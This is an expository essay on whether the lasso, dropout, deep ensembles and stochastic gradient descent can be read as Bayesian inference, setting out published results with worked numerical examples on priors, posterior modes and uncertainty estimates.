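The Laplace distribution looks like two exponential curves back to back, with a sharp peak at zero. Its density is proportional to e^(−τ|β|), where a larger τ means a narrower distribution. If β has this prior and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the log posterior is

−(y − β)² / 2σ² − τ|β|

plus a constant. Multiplying by −σ² gives ½(y − β)² + σ²τ|β|, which is the lasso with λ = σ²τ. The lasso estimate is therefore the posterior mode under a Laplace prior.

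The algebra is as sound as it was for ridge regression, but there the posterior mean and mode were the same number, and here they differ. With noise variance 1, the posterior mean is

y − λ(P₊ − P₋),

where P₊ and P₋ are the posterior probabilities that β is positive and that it is negative. For a measurement of 3 with λ = 1, β is almost certainly positive, and the mean is 2.03, close to the lasso's 2. For a measurement of 0.6, the two probabilities are about 65% and 35%, and the mean is 0.29, where the lasso gives 0. The Laplace prior also gives no probability at all to β being exactly zero. Someone who really held it would be certain that every coefficient the lasso removes is nonzero.

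### Drawing the unknowns from the Laplace distribution

If the lasso works because of its Laplace prior, it should do well when the true coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011) analyzes this case.

In noiseless compressed sensing, an engineer wants to recover a signal of N numbers from m measurements, where m is smaller than N. Each measurement is a sum of all N numbers with random weights. Infinitely many signals fit the measurements exactly, so a method has to choose among them. The lasso, in its noiseless form, chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Least squares chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, as ridge regression does when its penalty shrinks to zero. The least squares solution is the posterior mode under a normal prior.

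A method that looks for a few large entries can do well only if a few entries make up most of the signal. They don't when the entries are drawn from a Laplace distribution, where the largest 1% account for 16% of the total squared size and the largest 10% for about 60%.

Gribonval and colleagues then compared least squares with an "oracle", an idealised sparse method that starts with the positions of the k largest entries and fits only those. Its error, as a share of the signal's squared size, is the share outside the k largest entries divided by 1 − k/m. Increasing k reduces the share left out but also shrinks the divisor, because fitting more entries from the same measurements makes the fit less stable. Least squares has an error of 1 − m/N for any signal.

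Suppose N is 10,000 and m is 1,000. Least squares has an error of 90%. With k = 100, the oracle's error is 0.84/0.9, or 93%, and no other k improves on that by as much as one point. So even a method that is given the locations of the large entries does worse than least squares. Gribonval and colleagues found that this happens whenever m is below about 15% of N. The lasso has to find the large entries, and in their simulations with N = 256 it beat least squares only when m was above about 65% of N.

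So the mode under the true prior has a larger squared error than the mode under a false one. This is consistent with Bayes' theorem, which implies that the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error for these signals. But it is a serious problem for the Laplace reading, because the lasso performs badly in exactly the situation that is supposed to explain its success.

The lasso suits signals with much heavier tails than the Laplace distribution. If the entries come from a distribution with infinite variance, the lasso's relative error goes to zero as N grows, for any fixed ratio of m to N. If the average fourth power of the entries is finite, as it is for the Laplace distribution, least squares beats the oracle when that ratio is small enough. Gribonval and colleagues tested which case fits real photographs by examining their wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum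 of small waves. At resolutions from 8 × 8 to 256 × 256 pixels, a density that falls off as roughly the 2.67th power of the coefficient's size fitted well, and it has infinite variance. A relative of the Laplace distribution fitted the smallest patches well but quickly got worse at higher resolutions.

### One penalty weight for two jobs

Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors*, studied the Laplace prior in the opposite situation, where most of the unknowns are exactly zero. They considered n separate measurements, each with noise variance 1, of which at most s have a nonzero true value. With λ around √(2 log n), the lasso's total squared error is of the order of s log n, which is close to the best any method can guarantee. The full posterior under the same prior is much less accurate. Even if every true value is zero, it puts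 almost no probability on values whose total squared error is much below n/log n.

For n = 10,000, λ is 4.29. If all the true values are zero, the lasso's total squared error averages about 0.02, because hardly any measurement exceeds 4.29. A random draw from the posterior has a total squared error of about 1,000, because each of the 10,000 coefficients has a posterior variance of about 0.1. The posterior mean averages out this spread but still has a total squared error of about 100.

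Castillo and colleagues explain this by a conflict between the large λ needed to remove noise and the small λ needed to make large coefficients plausible under the prior. Suppose ten of the true coefficients are 10 and the rest are zero. With λ = 4.29, the Laplace prior has a standard deviation of 0.33 and gives a coefficient as large as 10 a probability of about one in 4 billion billion. Making such coefficients plausible would take a standard deviation of about 10, which means λ = 0.14. The lasso would then set only 11% of the zero coefficients to zero and leave most of the noise in the estimates.

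The lasso works despite the large λ because the error this adds is limited. It underestimates each real effect by 4.29, which adds about 18 to the total squared error per effect. With ten real effects, the total is about 190, compared with 10,000 for the raw measurements. The mode's added error comes only from this bias, whereas the full posterior also has error from its spread on each of the 9,990 zeros. "Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors" concludes that the lasso's success must be due to the geometry of the mode, "not to the Bayesian connection", and calls the full posterior "a useless object".

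The conflict over λ also affects predictions. Ročková's *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference for Sparse High-dimensional Regression* (2024) examines how well the Laplace prior predicts the whole distribution of a new set of measurements. Suppose s of the n coefficients are nonzero. Ignoring constants, good prediction requires λ to be at least (n − s)/(s log(n/s)) for the zero coefficients and at most √log(n/s) for the nonzero ones. With 10,000 coefficients, ten of them nonzero, these bounds are about 145 and 2.6.

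The usual choice of λ also makes the prior depend on the sample size. In a regression with p predictors of typical size 1, it is about 2√(n log p), where n is now the number of observations. With 1,000 predictors, λ is 53 for 100 observations and 526 for 10,000, so the Laplace prior's standard deviation falls from 0.027 to 0.0027. The prior behind the minimax survey estimate has the same defect. This choice of λ makes sense as a way of keeping noise out, because the total pull of the noise on each coefficient grows with √n, but not as a description of anyone's beliefs about the coefficients.

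### Is the lasso a posterior mean?

The lasso is not the posterior mean under any prior, so a defender of the Bayesian reading cannot replace the mode with the mean. Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows that the posterior mean increases with the measurement at a rate equal to the posterior variance divided by the noise variance. That rate is always positive unless the prior puts all its probability on one value, in which case the posterior mean is constant everywhere. The lasso is constant between −λ and λ but changes outside that range, so no prior can produce it.

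Rémi Gribonval proved in 2011 that, under Gaussian noise, the posterior mean for any prior is also a penalised fit. It is the x that minimises ½(y − x)² + φ(x), for some penalty φ that depends on the prior. Unless the prior is normal, φ differs from the penalty that gives the posterior mode, which is the noise variance times minus the log of the prior. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators*, extended the result to some other kinds of noise.

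For example, suppose an unknown is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the noise variance is 1. The posterior mean is tanh(y), which always lies strictly between −1 and 1. For this to be the minimum of the penalised fit, the slope of φ at x must be the measurement that leads to x, minus x itself. Integrating gives

φ(x) = ½[(1 + x) log(1 + x) + (1 − x) log(1 − x)] − ½x².

This penalty is smallest at zero and largest at the two ends. Anyone who interpreted the fit as a posterior mode would conclude that its user considered zero the most plausible value, but zero is impossible under the actual prior.

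Gribonval and Nikolova call this kind of mistake a "reverse reading". Taking the posterior mode under a Laplace prior gives the lasso, but it doesn't follow that people who use the lasso believe in that prior. The same formula can come from a different prior with a different estimate, or from no prior.

A prior shouldn't change when the measurements become more precise, and Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, asked whether the penalty can stay the same too. For the posterior mode it can, because the noise variance t affects only the weight on the fit, so the estimate minimises R(x) + (x − y)²/2t with the same R for every t. But Liu proved that if the unknown is limited to a bounded range and the prior doesn't put all its probability on a single value, no single R gives the posterior mean at two different noise levels.

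The proof takes two noise levels and compares the penalty that works at one with the penalty that works at the other. With a suitable constant added to each penalty, their difference is positive inside the range and falls to zero at its outermost point. If one penalty worked at both levels, the difference would be constant. In the example with −1 and 1, the penalties for noise variances 2 and 3 differ by (1 − x²)/12, which is 0.083 in the middle and zero at the ends. Normal priors are an exception, because each has a single quadratic penalty that works at every noise level.

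The difference may not matter much in practice. In Liu's example, using the penalty for variance 2 when the variance is 3 raises the average squared error by 0.0026, and the smallest possible error is about 0.74. But the difference distinguishes the two readings, because a user who keeps the same penalty at every noise level can be computing posterior modes but cannot be computing exact posterior means for an unknown of this kind.

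### Corners

The explanation that passes these tests uses no prior for the coefficients. Suppose there are two unknowns and one measurement, β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, so the possible answers form a line. The points where |β₁| + |β₂| is at most r form a diamond with its corners on the axes. As r increases from zero, the diamond first touches the line at the corner (0, 1), so the lasso sets one coefficient to zero. The points where β₁² + β₂² is at most some number form a disc, which has no corners. As the disc grows, it first touches the line at (0.4, 0.8), so least squares makes both coefficients nonzero.

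With many unknowns, the diamond has many corners and edges, where most coefficients are zero. A randomly tilted set of possible answers tends to touch the diamond there first. This happens because |β| has a kink at zero. Shrinking a coefficient reduces the lasso penalty by λ per unit, however small the coefficient already is, whereas the reduction per unit under a squared penalty approaches zero as the coefficient does.

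If only k of the N unknowns are nonzero and the measurements have random Gaussian weights, the noiseless lasso recovers the unknowns exactly, with high probability, from about 2e × k log(N/k) measurements, where e is about 2.718. With k = 10 and N = 10,000, that is about 380 measurements. This result holds whatever the nonzero values are. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection* (2026) notes that no method could reduce the number of measurements by more than a logarithmic factor.

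A similar theorem covers signals that are only roughly sparse, and it also accounts for the lasso's failure on Laplace signals. Under this theorem, the lasso's total absolute error is at most C times the total absolute size of all entries outside the k largest. C is never below 2, and the theorem gives no bound once k exceeds about 18% of N. The largest 18% of Laplace entries hold 49% of the total absolute size, so the bound is at least twice the remaining 51%, or 102% of the total. Guessing all zeros would give an error of 100%. The geometry therefore predicts when the lasso will succeed and when there is no reason to expect it to, while predictions based on the Laplace prior are wrong in both cases.

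### An argument about the sky

The Laplace reading has led scientists to reject a method for a bad reason. Our galaxy hides part of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Some researchers fill the gap with a lasso-type method. They describe the sky as a sum of wave patterns on a sphere and, among the maps that agree with the visible part, choose the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. Simulations indicated that the filled-in maps preserved the statistics that two later studies needed.

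Other cosmologists objected that the method assumes Laplace coefficients, whereas in the standard theory they are Gaussian and the sky has no preferred direction. Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective*, replied that the method assumes no distribution and needs only the sorted sizes of the coefficients to fall off quickly, as they do in nine years of data from the WMAP satellite. Gaussian coefficients can also have this property if their variances differ enough.

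The critics also complained that nobody had proved the method preserves the original statistics of the sky. Starck and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that the standard Gaussian method doesn't preserve them either. Its estimates vary less than the true values, as any shrunken estimates do.

Their logic seems right, though it doesn't show that the sparse method is best, and they don't say it is. If the sky is Gaussian and its power spectrum is known, the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error. But the spectrum is one of the things cosmologists want to learn from the maps. Looking for the implicit prior misled the critics here, because they mistook the prior they found for an assumption of the method.

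### Priors with real mass at zero

Bayesians can reply that the Laplace distribution is the wrong prior for a sparse problem. Someone who thinks that most coefficients are zero should use a prior that gives zero a positive probability. This is called a "spike and slab" prior, where the spike is the probability at zero and the slab is a wide distribution for the other coefficients. One number then sets how many coefficients are expected to be zero and another sets how large the rest are expected to be, while the lasso has only λ to control both.

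Suppose each of the 10,000 coefficients has a 0.1% chance of being nonzero, and the nonzero ones follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 10. A coefficient measured at 6 then has a 99.98% chance of being nonzero, and its posterior mean is 5.9. The lasso with λ = 4.29 estimates it as 1.7. For a coefficient measured at 1, the posterior mean is about 0.0002, and the lasso estimate is zero.

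Castillo and colleagues proved that the posterior from priors of this kind converges to sparse coefficients about as fast as the lasso. Under suitable conditions on the predictors, it also identifies which coefficients are nonzero, and its spread correctly measures the remaining uncertainty. Their best results are for priors in which the probability of having s nonzero coefficients falls slightly faster than exponentially in s. Ročková found that spike-and-slab priors also fix the forecasts, even when the number of real effects isn't known beforehand.

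Spike-and-slab priors are hard to compute with because the posterior is spread over every possible subset of the predictors. In 2015, Castillo and colleagues reported that the available algorithms could handle hundreds or thousands of predictors, far fewer than the lasso can. Gribonval's theorem offers a way round this in principle, since the posterior mean is also a penalised fit. But *Bayesian l₀-regularized Least Squares* (2017) shows that the penalty for these priors is typically not convex. It can have several low points, and with many correlated predictors a search may stop at the wrong one. The lasso avoids this problem because its penalty is convex, so any low point is the lowest.

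Gribonval and Nikolova also suggest that the lasso approximates the posterior mean under a heavy-tailed prior. That would suit the universal claim better than the Laplace reading does. The approximation is plausible in compressed sensing, where the lasso and the posterior mean both come close to recovering the signal. It can be poor for single measurements, as with the estimates of 5.9 and 1.7.

### A loss that favours the mode

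Another reply is to keep the Laplace prior and change the loss. Burger and Lucka showed in 2014 that for a wide class of priors the posterior mode is the Bayes rule for a proper loss function, not only for the all-or-nothing loss. For the lasso with one unknown and noise variance 1, the proper loss is half the squared error, plus 2λ times the absolute value of the estimate if the estimate has the wrong sign.

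For a positive estimate b, the expected extra loss is 2λbP₋, so the best b is the posterior mean minus 2λP₋. The posterior mean is y − λ(P₊ − P₋), and subtracting 2λP₋ gives y − λ(P₊ + P₋). The two probabilities add up to one, so the best estimate is y − λ, which is the lasso estimate.

Under this loss, the lasso is exactly the Bayes rule for a Laplace prior. But Gribonval and Nikolova object that this kind of loss makes our preferences depend on our beliefs. The penalty for a wrong sign uses the same λ as the prior, so it grows when we expect smaller effects, which is no reason to dislike wrong signs more. The change of loss also doesn't help someone who wants a small squared error, since the lasso still does badly by that measure on Laplace signals.

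Still, the mean isn't always the better estimate. Gribonval and Nikolova credit Jérôme Idier with an example from phase unwrapping, where the unknown is an angle and full turns make no difference. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between 10° and 370°, which are the same direction. Either mode gives the right direction, but the mean, 190°, points the opposite way. Squared error is the wrong loss for that problem, so a Bayesian would choose another one.

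### The sparse-recovery challenge

Steinhardt used a problem of this kind in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* to challenge the idea that one can always deal with limited computing power by approximating Bayes. The problem has a million unknown coefficients, of which 100 are nonzero, and 10,000 measurements. The true prior is known exactly, which favors the Bayesian, but the direct calculation has to consider about 10⁴⁴² possible sets of nonzero coefficients. The noiseless lasso solves the problem easily, and by the formula above, about 5,000 measurements are enough.

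Yudkowsky suspected that the problem as stated was NP-hard. Steinhardt answered that this doesn't matter for random measurements, because a Gaussian matrix has the restricted isometry property with overwhelming probability. Such a matrix roughly preserves the length of every sparse signal, and the lasso then returns the exact answer. Yudkowsky said he would try something much like the lasso himself. He might also fit all the coefficients by a Bayesian method with a squared penalty, throw away the small ones and repeat. He saw both algorithms as just ways to search a Bayesian landscape, where the height of each point is the probability of that solution.

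Any 10,000 columns of a random Gaussian matrix with 10,000 rows are independent, so every wrong solution that fits the measurements has at least 9,901 nonzero coefficients. A Bayesian who knows that only 100 coefficients are nonzero therefore gives the true solution a probability of one. Yudkowsky is right that the lasso finds the Bayesian answer, which here follows from the sparse prior. But the geometry, not that prior, explains why minimising a sum of absolute values finds it.

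The lasso and an ideal Bayesian also give different results when measurements are scarce. With 500 measurements, the true solution is still the only one with 100 nonzero coefficients, so an ideal Bayesian would recover it exactly, while the lasso would almost certainly fail. This gap shows how much a better method could improve on the lasso, but it doesn't provide a practical way to search the 10⁴⁴² possible sets of nonzero coefficients.

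## Dropout, deep ensembles and stochastic gradient descent

Like the lasso, almost every trained neural network gives one answer where a Bayesian would average over many. A network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as turning negative sums into zero. Training starts with random weights and tries to reduce a loss, often minus the log of the probability that the network assigns to the right answers. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a small random batch of examples, finds the slope of their loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight slightly downhill. Most people also add a penalty on the squared weights, called weight decay, which corresponds to a normal prior as in ridge regression, so the result is something like a posterior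 mode.

Averaging predictions over the whole posterior would also show how uncertain they are, but nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers have argued that dropout, deep ensembles and stochastic gradient descent, all adopted for other reasons, approximate it.

### Dropout as inference

Nitish Srivastava and colleagues published dropout in 2014 as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. At every training step, the program switches off each unit with a fixed probability, so no unit can depend on particular other units. To make predictions, people normally switch all the units on and scale the weights down to compensate.

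Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, derived the same training procedure from variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/posterior) when the weights follow the simpler distribution q. It involves the unknown posterior, but up to a constant it equals

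(average of −log likelihood under q) + (divergence of q from the prior),

and a program can estimate both parts.

For dropout, q starts from one stored set of weights. Each unit's outgoing weights all keep their stored values with probability p and are otherwise all zero, so a draw from q is the stored network with some units switched off. One draw per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the first part, and dropout training uses this estimate as its loss. With a normal prior, the second part is approximately a multiple of the sum of the squared stored weights, which is weight decay. Training a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore variational inference. The underlying model is a deep Gaussian process, a prior over functions built from several layers of random functions.

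The derivation suggested a new way to make predictions, called Monte Carlo dropout. If q approximates the posterior, users can leave dropout on, run the network many times on the same input, and take the average as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani tried it on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the data, both ordinary dropout and Monte Carlo dropout predicted implausible values, but ordinary dropout did so confidently, while Monte Carlo dropout gave a wide spread. The method adds no computation to training. The appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* adds that interpreting dropout as approximate Bayesian inference helps to explain why it prevents overfitting.

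The derivation also shows how much noise a user assumes. If the prior on each weight has variance 1/l² and the training loss is the average over N examples plus λ times the squared weights, the noise variance is 2Nλ/(pl²). With p = 0.9, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001, that is 0.22 for 1,000 examples and 2.2 for 10,000. A user who collects ten times as much data without changing λ therefore assumes either ten times the noise variance or a tenth of the prior variance. The lasso's penalty has a similar problem.

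### A spread that does not narrow

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution does not concentrate as data accumulate. Suppose a network with one unit estimates the average of some measurements, which is 2. Without weight decay, training with a dropout probability of 0.5 sets the weight to 2. Predictions are 0 or 2 with equal probability, so their variance is 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, whether there are ten measurements or ten million. With a flat prior and a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior variance is 0.1 after ten measurements and one ten-millionth after ten million.

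Adding units reduces the spread, but for a given estimate the spread still doesn't depend on the amount of data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), calculated that with d units the standard deviation is the mean times √((1 − p)/(dp)). With 100 units and p = 0.5, an estimate of 2 has a standard deviation of 0.2 whether it is based on one measurement or a billion. An estimate near zero has almost no spread even after a single measurement.

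This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one slightly better than the other. Each round, it draws an estimate for each machine from its current distribution and plays the one with the higher estimate. With a real posterior, it plays the worse machine less and less often. With dropout on ten units and p = 0.5, it keeps playing the worse machine at least once every 2,000 rounds or so, however long it runs. Osband and colleagues call this bound very conservative.

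Gal responded by fitting the dropout rate too, as part of q. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, he proved for linear regression that the fitted rate goes to zero as the amount of data grows to infinity, so q narrows to a point. For the one-unit network, formulas in the thesis give the spread in smaller samples. The table assumes a standard normal prior, a noise variance of 1 and measurements that average 2.

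| Measurements | Exact posterior variance | Dropout, p fixed at 0.5 | Dropout, p fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.83 | 0.00000004 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | almost exactly 0 |

With a fixed dropout rate, the variance increases as data arrive because the weight grows towards 2. Fitting the rate makes the variance fall far too quickly. After ten measurements, the fitted probability of switching the unit off is about one in 80 million.

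Larger networks behave less abruptly. *Concrete Dropout* (2017), a paper on learning the dropout rate during training, reported that the learned rates fell as the number of handwritten digits in the training set grew, reaching zero in the first two layers. Accuracy matched hand-tuned dropout at 98.6%. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate eventually improves the approximation, but point out that there is no guarantee of how quickly.

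Many users don't fit the dropout rate this way. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) tried a grid of rates and chose 12.5% because it gave the highest accuracy. On the Bayesian reading, the rate helps determine the width of the posterior, and accuracy is a poor guide to that width.

### Is there a posterior to approximate?

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a more basic problem with some versions. One is Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each unit's output by a random number around 1 instead of switching the unit off. Its Bayesian derivation uses a prior on each weight w proportional to 1/|w|. This prior is improper because it puts the same mass on sizes between 0.1 and 1 as between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on towards zero without end.

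An improper prior can still lead to a proper posterior, as the flat prior does in regression. The log-uniform prior generally doesn't, because the data hardly ever rule out a weight of zero, so the posterior has infinite mass around zero. Restricting the size of the weight to a range between two positive limits makes the posterior proper, but the posterior then depends on the limits. Suppose the probability of a "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and the data are a single "yes". If the size of w must lie between 0.1 and 10, its posterior mean is 1.9. The mean rises to 10.7 with limits of 0.01 and 100, and to 72 with limits of 0.001 and 1,000.

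Hron and colleagues conclude that Gaussian dropout is a form of penalised maximum likelihood and, like the lasso, is not Bayesian. They think it can still work well because the variational objective cancels the infinities that spoil the posterior.

Ordinary dropout has a proper normal prior, but its objective is undefined because the divergence between its approximate posterior q and the prior doesn't exist. q puts all its probability on a finite set of points, to which a normal prior gives no probability. Gal and Ghahramani repaired this by replacing the points with very narrow normal distributions, and Gal's thesis used a fine grid of values instead. Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same objective, after subtracting a term that grows without limit but is the same for every candidate q. Their proof made the repair rigorous but left open whether minimising the repaired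 objective gives a good approximation to the posterior.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, tested that on a model with ten weights, for which they could calculate the exact posterior. Dropout allows only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the model, and none of them was the true one, so dropout gave the true model probability zero. This criticism alone is weak, since a million draws from the exact posterior would almost certainly miss the true weights too. Their more serious criticism is that a single set of stored weights determines all 1,024 versions, so dropout's distribution has many peaks even when the true posterior has only one.

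Another suggested reading is that dropout adds a random on/off switch to each weight. Training estimates the weights by their mode and never updates the distribution of the switches. If that's right, the spread in Monte Carlo dropout comes from the prior on the switches, which would explain why more data don't reduce it.

Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, do away with the posterior over weights. They show that dropout training maximises a lower bound on the log posterior of a family of models that share weights but differ in how they make predictions. The bound is tightest for the model with no dropout at prediction time. In a language model, turning dropout down after training steadily lowered the loss on the training text, from 2.88 with full dropout to 2.73 with none. So using the whole network at prediction time, which is a shortcut in the Bayesian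 reading, may better match what training optimises.

If dropout approximates a Gaussian process, as the Bayesian reading holds, its uncertainty should grow away from the data. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this by training small networks on 15, 50 or 150 points from a known curve with a gap in the middle. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process and of a network with a sampled posterior grew in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the uncertainty from dropout stayed nearly constant. In two dimensions, dropout failed in the same way around a hole in the data, even with 10,000 training points. The paper calls for more experiments before rejecting the method, but its results differ from the Mauna Loa plots and show that the prediction is false for at least some ordinary networks. The Bayesian reading did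 lead people to a measure of uncertainty that takes little compute and is still used, though they need to check it on each problem.

### Deep ensembles

In the one-dimensional tests, Djupskås and colleagues got a more Bayesian-looking result by combining networks trained from different random starting points. Deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, use this idea by averaging the predictions of several separately trained copies of a network. If three networks give a picture a 90%, 80% and 40% chance of showing a cat, the ensemble gives it 70%, and their disagreement is a sign that the prediction may be unreliable.

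Ensembles usually give better predictions and better measures of uncertainty than networks with an explicit approximate posterior. For years most researchers described them as a successful non-Bayesian alternative, but in 2020 Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued that they were closer to Bayesian averaging than many methods with Bayesian names. A network's posterior has many peaks, one for each very different way of fitting the data, and separately trained networks tend to land on different peaks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that common variational methods concentrate around one peak and so miss the disagreement between peaks. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) offers the same contrast, between dropout and ensembles, as a hypothesis. A 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues, which used a great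 deal of computation to sample network posteriors, supported it by showing that ensemble predictions can come close to the Bayesian ones.

Osband and colleagues had already pointed out that no prior determines how much the networks in an ensemble differ. They differ only as much as different starting points lead to different solutions. In the earlier example with one predictor and two observations, least squares has a unique solution, so separately trained regressions would all give a coefficient of 2.

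Osband and colleagues' remedy gives each member its own draw from the prior. For the regression, each member adds fresh noise to the two observations, draws a coefficient from the normal prior with variance 0.1, and fits the noisy data with a penalty for moving away from that draw. The members' estimates then have mean 1 and variance 0.05, exactly matching the posterior. For networks, they instead add a fixed random function to each member, and the match is no longer exact.

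In 2024 Veit Wild and colleagues studied an idealised version of ensemble training and concluded that it is Bayesian only if the members train together, with a loss term that pushes them apart.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reached the opposite conclusion by choosing the prior from the data. They look for the prior that makes the observed data most probable, as one can do for the penalty in ridge regression, but they consider every possible distribution over the weights. The probability of the data under a prior is the likelihood averaged over that prior, so it is highest when the prior puts all its probability on weights with the maximum likelihood. Suppose three trained networks all reach that maximum, and the prior gives each a probability of 1/3. Their likelihoods are equal, so each also has a posterior probability of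 1/3. Averaging the three networks' predictions is then an exact Bayesian average.

The proof is correct, and it doesn't contradict Wild and colleagues, who kept the prior fixed. But the result explains very little, because almost any maximum likelihood method can be interpreted this way. If a coin lands heads three times in a row, the prior that makes this most probable is certainty that the coin always lands heads. The posterior is the same, and the exact Bayesian forecast gives tails zero probability. Likewise, a single trained network is the exact Bayesian average under a prior that puts all its probability on that network. This prior and the ensemble's prior make the data equally probable, so the theory gives no reason to prefer five networks to one.

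The exactness also depends on the networks having the same likelihood. Suppose two networks trained on 50,000 examples differ by 0.001 in average loss. The better network's likelihood is then e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the other's. If the prior gives both the same probability, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on the better one, whereas an ensemble still gives each a weight of one half.

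Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say that infinitely many priors are equally good by their criterion, and that such priors may be too strong because applying Bayes' theorem doesn't change them. They infer that a less extreme prior might give better uncertainty estimates, and point to a method with the same motivation that Luhuan Wu and Sinead Williamson published in 2024. Its good results support the inference, although the method came before the theory.

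Taiga Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble measures uncertainty about as well. This also casts doubt on the view that ensembles work by averaging over different explanations of the data. They may instead work mainly because averaging makes predictions more accurate.

The interpretation by Osband and colleagues led to the clearest prediction, that an ensemble without a prior would be overconfident where the data are uninformative. If a program that learns by trial and error has only received rewards of zero, every member of a plain ensemble can learn to predict zero everywhere, and nothing then leads the program to explore. In their experiments, ensembles with random prior functions learned to find rare rewards in problems too large for dropout, even with a tuned dropout rate.

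### Stochastic gradient descent as a sampler

SGD may also sample from a posterior. For example, it can estimate an average from 1,000 measurements with variance 1 by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving a fraction ε of the way towards a randomly chosen measurement. The estimate never settles, but eventually varies around the sample average with variance ε/(2 − ε). For ε = 0.1, this variance is 0.053, while the posterior variance under a flat prior is 0.001. With ε = 2/1001, the two variances are equal, and recording the estimate from time to time gives approximate draws from the posterior.

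In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei showed that SGD with a constant step size settles into a stable distribution around the best weights, and that one can choose its settings to make this distribution approximate the posterior well.

With more than one weight, SGD usually can't match the posterior using a single step size. Suppose a regression has two uncorrelated predictors, one ten times as large as the other. The larger one's coefficient has a posterior variance 100 times smaller. But for small steps SGD makes both coefficients vary equally, because the larger predictor multiplies both the pull towards the best value and the variance of the noise in that pull by 100. To match the posterior, that predictor's coefficient needs a step 100 times smaller than the other's. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization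 and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), by Samuel Smith and Quoc Le, states more generally that SGD with a single step size would sample from a posterior, possibly a sharpened or flattened one, if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction.

Ordinary training also differs from this in that people usually shrink the steps towards the end so that the weights stop moving. *MCMC* (2025), a survey of sampling methods, distinguishes SGD, which looks for one best point, from Langevin sampling, which deliberately adds noise to each step to sample the posterior. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) says that people who train networks with SGD may be doing approximate Bayesian inference "whether we realize it or not", but that is true only under the conditions on step size and noise.

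In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Chris Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with Bayesian sampling by looking at trained networks' predictions instead of their weights. If you set a network's weights at random an enormous number of times and kept only the networks that got every training example right, their predictions on new examples would follow a Bayesian posterior, with the distribution of the random weights as the prior. Mingard and colleagues estimated how probable each set of predictions is under that posterior and how often SGD arrives at the same set.

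The two probabilities were closely correlated across several standard networks and data sets. Both were concentrated on the same tiny fraction of functions, which were simple and generalised well. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD isn't the main reason networks generalise, and that most of the preference for simple functions comes from the prior. The choice of training algorithm still made smaller differences that the Bayesian calculation doesn't predict.

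### Cold posteriors

If SGD works because it approximates Bayesian inference, more exact inference should work at least as well. Florian Wenzel and colleagues tested this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) by sampling network posteriors as carefully as they could. Predictions averaged over the posterior were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD.

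Wenzel and colleagues found that neural networks predicted much better with a "cold" posterior than with the correct one, for example in a 20-layer image classifier trained on small photographs. A cold posterior is the correct posterior sharpened by raising it to the power 1/T, with a "temperature" T well below 1. With T = 1/2, the foreman who put the probability of a worn machine at 60% would report 69%, because squaring the posterior counts both his prior and the faulty part twice. Wenzel and colleagues asked what use more accurate approximations are if the posterior itself is poor. The same question arose for the full posterior under a Laplace prior.

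One of several explanations proposed since then concerns how people assemble image collections. If a photograph enters the collection only when five people agree on its label, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five say "cat" is 0.8⁵ = 0.33. A Bayesian who knew this would raise the likelihood to the fifth power, which is like giving it a temperature of 1/5. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this accounts for only part of the effect.

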